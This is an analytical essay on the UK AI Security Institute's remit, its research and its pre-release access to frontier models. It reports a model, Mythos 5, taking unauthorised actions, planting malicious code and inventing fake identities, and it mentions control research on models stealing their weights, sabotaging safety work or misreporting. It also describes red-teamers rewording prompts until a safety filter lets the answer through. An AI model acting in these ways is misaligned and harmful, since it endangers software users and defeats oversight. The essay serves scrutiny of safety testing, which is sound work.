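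The UK government promised a second round that summer in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. In March, the AI Security Institute still expected to reopen applications in the summer, according to *Our priority research areas*. By August, the institute considered a similar programme in 2026 unlikely, according to *The Alignment Project*, but it expected to offer other academic grants.

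The institute gave no reason. Irving's departure is an obvious possible reason, because the alignment team had offered grant holders an expert to discuss their work with, and some of those experts had left. Other possible reasons are that the first round took a lot of work to manage and that the fund depended on more than a dozen outside backers. A lack of government money is a less likely reason, since ministers promised the institute another £120 million in October.

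The AI Security Institute continued the testing side of its alignment work. In October, Kirk's group was recruiting research fellows for projects on models that misrepresent their own work and models that notice when they are being tested. In November, the institute's *About* page still listed alignment as a research area, and Irving remains an adviser. The institute can therefore still check whether a company's model is behaving badly, but it is unclear who there, if anyone, is still working on proofs that a future model won't behave badly.

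### The 2025 renaming and the security agencies

Ministers made the largest public change to the institute's remit. The Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days later Kyle (2025), in *Letter AI Security Institute*, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

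A written statement from the same day, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025), announced a new criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office. It also named the institute's government partners, including the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre.

Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", while his department said it would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech, according to Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’*. Both statements can't be quite right, because the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had included bias in the institute's founding plans. The research agenda published that May had six risk areas:

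- cyber misuse
- dual-use science, which covers biology and chemistry
- criminal misuse
- autonomous systems
- societal resilience
- human influence

Bias was not among them, but work on loss of control continued, and societal resilience, which includes over-reliance on AI and disruption to jobs, was new that year. The focus therefore narrowed less than the new name suggests.

The new team's first tests reflected what ministers wanted. Working with other parts of government, the institute wrote requests for help with crimes, such as how to embezzle from an employer without detection, and reworded each one many times. It gave the requests to various models and used another model to grade each reply as a refusal, an unsubstantial answer or a substantial one. The institute acknowledged that its method was limited because it used only text, asked each question once, and measured willingness to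 help, not whether the help would work.

Security agencies influence the other tests at an early stage. For cyber misuse, the institute first works with the National Cyber Security Centre and others to identify attacks that could do serious harm. It then decides which abilities a model would need to carry them out, and builds tests for those abilities. It had more than 80 of these tests by May 2025. A former OpenAI engineer could greatly improve the tests without having any say over which attacks they represent.

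The institute left its biology and chemistry work out of the published agenda, so public evidence will make the agencies look less important than they are and researchers who publish look more important than they are.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, saw the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to advanced AI for defence and national security. Its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* also warned that such systems can endanger national security because they are vulnerable to cyberattack. The published agenda gives little support to the idea that the government was making this turn, because it is mostly about testing and limiting AI, but it wouldn't show classified projects.

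### Persuasion research from Oxford

Chris Summerfield, the Oxford neuroscientist, is the best example of an academic who shaped the institute's research. The founding plans already mentioned manipulation, but he changed how the institute studied it. Most of the institute's tests put questions to a model, whereas the human influence team mainly runs experiments on people.

Its largest study appeared in *Science* in December 2025. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain took part, many of whom talked to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade increased its effect on opinions by up to 51%, and instructions on how to argue increased it by up to 27%. Using a larger model or tailoring messages to the individual mattered less. The more persuasive models tended to be less accurate.

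In another experiment, one player tries to guess the other player's gender by chatting with them, and the other player may lie. Either player can be a chatbot, so researchers can measure how well AI deceives people and detects deception, without exposing anyone to real manipulation. Experiments like this are common in psychology but would be an unusual project for an engineer from a frontier lab.

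OpenAI listed persuasion as one of four tracked dangers in the 2023 version of its Preparedness Framework, its plan for managing severe risks, but dropped it in April 2025. The institute's human influence team continued its work after that decision and after the institute was renamed, and was still publishing in June 2026. This suggests that the institute did not simply take its list of risks from the companies.

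### Whether lab alumni import the companies' view of risk

People at frontier labs tend to worry more about what a very capable model could do than about harm from ordinary AI systems, such as software that treats job applicants unfairly. Companies also have a commercial reason to emphasize the dangers of very capable models, because these warnings make a model sound powerful, while evidence of bias invites lawsuits. If former lab employees bring this outlook to an institute, it may study the risks that companies already study and neglect the rest.

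Irving admitted he had worn "AI lab blinders", which gives this some support, although he was talking about which research methods were worthwhile, not which risks matter.

The dates are evidence against the strongest version of the objection. Loss of control was in the institute's founding plans of November 2023, when Leung had been there for about a month and Irving had not yet arrived. Two academics, Yarin Gal and David Krueger, had helped to plan the early research. The chair, Ian Hogarth, had published an essay in the Financial Times that April calling for a slower race to "God-like AI". Hogarth was an investor in AI companies but had not worked at a frontier lab. The founding plans also included bias, which ministers later dropped. There is no sign that the lab alumni asked for this or objected to it.

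Some of the work is also uncomfortable for the companies, and a company trying to steer the institute towards harmless subjects would be unlikely to choose it. The control team considers the use of AI systems inside frontier labs one of the most critical settings to study, because a model there might steal its own weights or sabotage safety research. Former lab staff know better than most people what access such a model would have.

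Because the institute concentrates on the most advanced models, it pays less attention to simpler systems that make decisions about benefits, policing or jobs, regardless of who works there. Its skills, software and relations with companies make another study of a frontier model easier than a first study of something else. Hiring researchers from frontier labs strengthens that tendency, but the government chose the focus before it hired most of them.

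Companies can also influence the research more directly by funding it. OpenAI gave £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, about a fifth of the first £27 million, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business are among the other backers. Alignment is reasonable for them to support, and the research may well be excellent, but their money enlarged one part of the institute's programme, and they could have funded it even if the institute had never hired anyone from an AI company.

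## Personal contacts and access to unreleased models

AI companies usually decide whether an institute can test their models before release. Recruits from OpenAI or Google DeepMind still know their former colleagues, so they may have helped institutes get this access. CEPA writes that the UK institute's recruits from the labs "helped build trust with companies", but gives no example. One way to check whether recruits helped is to compare the dates when access began, expanded and stopped with the dates when these people joined and left the institute.

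### How pre-release access works

A company usually agrees in general terms to work with an institute, then decides what to share for each model. For example, the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) offers the UK institute "priority technical access" to the company's frontier models. The Technology Secretary, Liz Kendall, and the head of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, signed it in December 2025. The memorandum lasts for 36 months, is voluntary and has no legal force. It doesn't specify how early the testers get a model, how long they keep it or what form it comes in.

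NIST drafted the American agreements to allow testing in classified environments. Evaluators from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national-security AI experts that the institute convenes.

Testers normally connect to a model on the company's own computers, much as a customer would, but they also get tools and information that customers don't. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI both gave the UK institute non-public tools and details of their safeguards, according to the AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. Anthropic also gave government researchers systems at several stages of development, unreleased configurations, and data from its safety filters, according to Ticong (2026), *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

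Those details help a red team a lot. When a question about a nerve agent gets no answer, a customer can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked its answer. A tester who sees the filter's score knows which defence to attack, and can reword the question and watch whether the score falls towards the level at which the answer would get through.

Nobody seems to have published a standard length for the testing period. The June 2026 US executive order allows for up to 30 days before a wider release, but companies can choose to offer less, and a company racing a rival to launch has good reason to do so.

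In return, the company gets the findings. When the US institute signed its first agreements in 2024, NIST planned to work with the UK institute to suggest safety improvements to Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic has since changed some of its defences because of what the government testers found. The company is not supposed to learn exactly how they found it, and this was one of the hardest points to settle when the British arrangement began.

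### The promises of 2023

The Downing Street meeting of May 2023 started with a discussion of what AI could do for the British economy. According to TIME, Rishi Sunak then surprised Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic by turning to the risks, and got each of them to agree to give the government access to new models before release.

Sunak announced the result on 12 June, saying the three companies had committed to give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes" (Sunak 2023, *PM London Tech Week speech*). Because of the "or", a company could have met this commitment by launching a model on Monday and letting British researchers use it heavily from Tuesday, ahead of other researchers. The British researchers would then have had no chance to find a problem before the public did.

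A small team in Downing Street was still trying to work out what access the companies had agreed to give. The companies might hand over the model weights, so that officials could run a model on secure government machines and study its insides, or they might only provide a link to a model on their own computers, where they could watch the tests.

The government asked for the model weights, and the labs refused. The weights are a company's most valuable property, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the company. The labs had also spent millions of dollars protecting them from theft, and feared that if one government got them, others would ask, including undemocratic ones. Officials soon realised that they could run their planned tests through a chat interface. They dropped the request and privately conceded that they should never have made it. They also concluded that good relations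 with the labs were more important than winning the argument.

The remaining problem was that companies could snoop on the tests. If the institute asked a model 200 questions about growing viruses and the company recorded them, the company could train its next model to refuse those questions and very similar ones. The next test would then look reassuring, even if the model still answered when the questions were phrased differently.

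Under a compromise, the labs would not log the institute's tests or ask individual testers to identify themselves, and the testers would not type classified information into the models. The testers use harmless substitutes instead. Geoffrey Irving, then the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that a model which can give detailed experimental advice about a harmless virus can do the same for a dangerous one.

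This is a sensible solution with two weak points. The tests run on the company's computers, so the institute largely has to trust that no logs exist. A harmless virus is also a good test of general laboratory skill, but it may not reveal whether a model knows a particular fact about a dangerous virus. Anonymity also limits the role of personal contacts, since a company that doesn't know who is testing its model can't do that person a favour.

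The government described its access to models more confidently in public than in private negotiations. In September 2023, the Frontier AI Taskforce wrote that the companies had already committed to "deep model access". Sunak went further at the Bletchley Park summit on 2 November, describing a "landmark agreement" between governments and companies to work together on testing new models before release (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*). In a later statement published by UK Parliament, the government welcomed the companies' commitments to allow this testing.

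The document behind these claims, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is much looser. In it, leaders of ten AI companies, including Meta, Microsoft and xAI, "recognised the importance" of working with governments on tests and acknowledged that testing should happen before and after deployment, but no company took on a specific duty. The governments recognised that they had a growing role in making sure that outsiders evaluate frontier models "developed within their countries". Nearly all the leading models come from American companies, so under this wording the testing was mainly the US government's job. Few people seem to have noticed this at the time, but it became important three years later.

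### From promises to agreements

In April 2024 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, summarised a Politico report that, despite earlier promises, only Google DeepMind had given the UK institute a model before release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Anthropic had launched Claude 3, then the most powerful public language model, without the UK institute testing it first. Its co-founder Jack Clark called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". A Meta spokesperson argued that an American company should only have to follow American rules, and people at other labs worried about leaks of trade secrets and delays to launches.

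Several readers of the newsletter doubted that the companies had broken a promise, because nobody could find a written one, so the newsletter's editors reworded their opening paragraph. The report may also have missed some tests, since the institute and the companies often don't disclose them. TIME was the first to report that the DeepMind model was Gemini Ultra, in January 2025, about a year after the test. Still, Clark's comment reads more like an excuse for not sharing a model than a denial.

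OpenAI made a formal agreement with the UK institute in June 2024, according to *OpenAI open to federal safety testing*, and both OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the US institute in August. The two governments already had a partnership that included joint tests, shared information and staff exchanges, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*. The institutes used it to test OpenAI's o1 together before its release on 5 December 2024 (NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* summarises the results). The UK institute had also tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its launch.

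Some companies then gave the institutes more access. Anthropic wrote in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that its work with the two institutes started as consultations and grew into regular testing during development. But when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, the UK institute had not had access to it before deployment, according to *60 U.K. lawmakers accuse Google of breaking AI safety pledge*. Google DeepMind told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute, evidently after the launch.

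The UK's 2025 agreements with AI companies linked safety to business. Anthropic's February agreement was about using its Claude assistant in public services, according to IT Pro's *UK government signs up Anthropic to improve public services*. Most of OpenAI's July agreement, published by the UK government as *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), concerns the use of AI in government and business, and investment in infrastructure. A short final section raises the possibility of a new programme for sharing technical information with the institute. Google DeepMind's agreement followed in December and included plans for using Gemini in government and schools.

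In May 2026 the US institute signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Microsoft also signed with the UK institute, as it announced in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*. The US institute had already renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI*.

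### Claude Mythos and the interruption of September 2026

In April 2026, the UK institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Claude Mythos Preview from Anthropic.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the simpler kind, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded in 73% of attempts at the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete a year earlier. The other kind simulates a whole attack, and Mythos was the first model to finish the institute's 32-step attack on a corporate network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

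Mythos could not complete a second simulation, which involved industrial control systems. The institute also pointed out that its test networks had no defenders trying to stop the attack, so the results don't show that Mythos could break into a well-protected company. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a month later the institute had a newer version, which finished the corporate attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10.

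Anthropic also let the institute test Mythos 5, which, after a US government review, was otherwise available only to selected American organisations. In 122 runs, the institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5, including the attempted attack on an open-source project. The institute had connected the models to the internet and deliberately switched off Anthropic's cyber safeguards. It found no real-world harm. Anthropic acknowledged failures in the security controls and the model's behaviour, and paused some external cyber evaluations.

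On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without letting the UK institute test it first. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, calls this the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. If the 2024 reports about Claude 3 were accurate, it wasn't the first, but it seems to have been the first since regular testing began.

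Three weeks later Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. According to Politico's sources, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with the British until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official explained that "they're American companies" and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The White House wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before partners got the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026).

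It is unclear why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, since it gave the model to American testing organisations. That makes it less likely that Anthropic wanted to tighten its controls after the incidents with Mythos 5 before letting outsiders test a successor, or that it resented the publicity, though either is conceivable. If the US official was right that the policy covered every new model, the policy probably applied to this one too.

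### Testing the explanations by their dates

Access to unreleased models could depend on personal contacts, political pressure, the companies' own interests, or the secret knowledge and skill that an institute offers. These explanations overlap but imply different timing. If contacts were the main cause, companies should grant access soon after their former employees join an institute, and sooner than companies with no former employees there.

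| Date | What happened to access | Known senior lab alumni at the institute concerned |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Three companies promise the UK "early or priority access" | None |
| Early 2024 | Google DeepMind shares Gemini Ultra with the UK; Anthropic does not share Claude 3 | Jade Leung, from OpenAI |
| June 2024 | OpenAI makes an agreement with the UK institute | Leung; Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind |
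| August 2024 | OpenAI and Anthropic sign with the US institute | Paul Christiano, from OpenAI |
| March 2025 | Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro without an early UK test | Leung and Irving |
| April 2026 | Anthropic shares Mythos with the UK institute | Leung and Irving |
| May 2026 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI sign with the US institute | Christiano |
| September 2026 | Anthropic withholds Mythos 5.1; the White House asks for a delay | Leung, with Irving as an adviser |
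| October 2026 | The White House reverses its request | Leung as vice-chair, with Irving as an adviser |

(The table leaves out Pawan Mudigonda, another former Google DeepMind researcher, whose starting date at the UK institute is unclear.)

The first row seriously weakens the contacts explanation. When Sunak won the promise, the department had one frontier AI researcher, who had come from a PhD, and Ian Hogarth had not yet taken over the Taskforce. The only contacts that mattered then were between Sunak and three chief executives.

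Personal contacts explain Google DeepMind's record even less well. The company shared Gemini Ultra before Irving started work at the institute, and withheld Gemini 2.5 Pro when he had been there for almost a year. The early Taskforce did include someone with DeepMind experience, so a more junior contact may have helped with Gemini Ultra. OpenAI reportedly still hadn't shared a model six months after Leung arrived, and its agreement with the UK came two months after that. An agreement with a large company might well take eight months to negotiate, so the delay is only weak evidence against Leung's influence.

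Anthropic gave the UK institute its most exclusive access, though none of the institute's known leaders has worked for the company. Hogarth had been an early investor in Anthropic, and Irving and Amodei had worked together on the 2018 paper on debate. But both links predate Anthropic's launch of Claude 3 without a British test, so they can't explain why the company later gave the institute much more access.

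In the United States, the timing best fits the contacts explanation in 2024. Christiano joined the institute in April, and four months later it signed agreements with OpenAI, where he had worked, and Anthropic, where he had been a trustee. But any new American institute would have approached these two companies first, and President Biden's executive order had given the government its own reasons to hurry.

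The agreements of 5 May 2026 came twelve days after the news of Collin Burns's removal. Chris Fall, who had just replaced him, had no known career at an AI company, and nobody at the institute has been publicly identified as a former employee of Google DeepMind, Microsoft or xAI. The companies must have started negotiating before Burns arrived, so the agreements are weak evidence of what he could have achieved with more time. But they show that three large companies were willing to sign without a former colleague in charge, just after the government had dismissed a director who came from a rival lab.

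Alarm about Mythos better explains the timing. Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026) reports that officials were increasingly worried about Mythos's hacking abilities, and that the administration had pledged in July 2025 to test companies' models for national security risks.

### Politics, interest and skill

Political pressure explains the sudden changes well. Sunak obtained the 2023 promise in a single meeting, and in September 2026 a request from the White House was enough to interrupt access that the UK institute had spent three years building. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the administration was already deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

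British pressure has been much less effective. Companies made public promises in 2023 but mostly did not give Britain early access to their models, and ministers had little to threaten American companies with. Sixty British lawmakers complained about Gemini 2.5 Pro in August 2025, and Google DeepMind signed its agreement on priority access in December. The complaint may have helped bring about the agreement, but the company also gained a chance to promote its products to the government.

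The companies' interests help explain what they would and would not share. Letting experts look for weaknesses requires little of a company and can prevent an embarrassing failure, whereas a company that hands over its weights could lose its main asset. Testing is also good publicity. Microsoft presented its 2026 agreements as a way to build confidence in advanced AI, and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company as one of the first to make such agreements.

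Cooperation can also influence regulation. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that the US institute should be strengthened and that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems under a single national regime. That would suit a company facing different laws in different states. In Britain, Labour promised before the 2024 election to introduce binding rules for the most powerful models, and a company that cooperates voluntarily can argue that such rules are unnecessary.

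A company's interests can too easily be used to explain its decisions afterwards. One can say that it shared a model for publicity, or that it didn't share the model because it wanted to launch sooner. Interests are a useful explanation only when something identifiable has changed. Mythos made Anthropic's claim that a model was too dangerous to release much more important, and a test by a respected foreign government made that claim more credible.

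The institute had also become more skilled. In 2023 it was asking chatbots questions. By April 2026 it had a 32-step attack that no model had ever finished, and earlier results to compare with those of new models. Anthropic has also named governments' expertise in national security as a reason to work with them. Skill therefore explains why the UK institute's access deepened over the years, and why it received Mythos when Canada's institute did not. Canada shares intelligence with Britain and the United States, but its institute had no team of testers ready.

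Secret knowledge and skill cannot explain why the institute lost access in September 2026, when it was presumably at least as capable as in April. They may explain why losing access for 17 days was unusual enough to make the news.

### Where contacts may have helped

Even if contacts did not cause the agreement, they could still have sped up a negotiation or made it more technically detailed, and a list of signing dates would not show either effect. A former lab employee knows which team controls access to a model, which requests will alarm the lawyers and what a company can provide with little effort.

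The most plausible case is the research partnership with Google DeepMind that accompanied the December 2025 agreement. The AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes shared data and ideas, joint publications, and work on monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The institute and the company had collaborated on such monitoring earlier in the year, and DeepMind researchers had also written with Irving on debate. The institute attributes the partnership to two years of joint work on model testing, which began before Irving arrived, though people who had worked together before may well have contributed to it.

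The safeguards work suggests that an institute can gain sensitive access without leaders who used to work at the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI gave the institute's red team some of the most sensitive information that any outside tester is known to have received, yet none of the team's publicly known leaders came from a frontier lab. The team probably gained the companies' trust by finding serious weaknesses and reporting them privately. The testers also had personal contacts at the companies, but they made them while working for the government.

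Lab alumni may therefore have affected access mainly by making the institute better at its job. This effect is hard to separate from CEPA's claim about trust, because companies have more reason to trust competent testers. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute, told CEPA that the institute succeeded because of early political will, freedom to operate, money and talented staff. He did not mention personal contacts at the labs, though someone who helped build the institute might not be inclined to mention them.

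A fair test would take similar requests to the same company, some handled by its former employees and some by other people, and compare how long each took and what the company provided. The institute could do this from its own records.

### The price of good relations

Irving told TIME that the institute wanted to preserve its relationships with the labs, which was hard to avoid in a "purely voluntary regime". This desire gives its staff a reason to be tactful with the labs, wherever they worked before.

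The clearest known drawback is the 2023 decision about weights, when officials put friendly relations ahead of the access they had asked for. That decision may not have hurt the early tests. But by early 2025 the institute could not examine the weights of frontier models for dangers, and Irving thought some of the experiments needed to rule out dangerous behaviour could only happen inside the companies. He also said the institute could not confidently rule out all risks with its tests.

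Secrecy is another drawback. The institute often doesn't publish its results or say whether a company acted on them, citing security and intellectual property. Both can be good reasons, but secrecy also protects companies from embarrassment, and outsiders can't tell which consideration decided a particular case. In *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, Hersey (2025) wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were building "cosier relationships with testing bodies" when no rules required them to share anything.

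The institute's report on Mythos 5 described a model from one of its most important partners trying to plant malicious code in a real project and inventing fake identities to get the code accepted. The institute would probably have left this out if it cared only about access.

A legal duty to share models would reduce the need for tact but not remove it. Even the EU's legal powers barely cover models before release. A British law would also have been difficult to enforce in September 2026 against American companies whose own government had asked them to wait. Irving told TIME that the institute would ask for model weights again, "more intensely", if it ever built a team able to study them.
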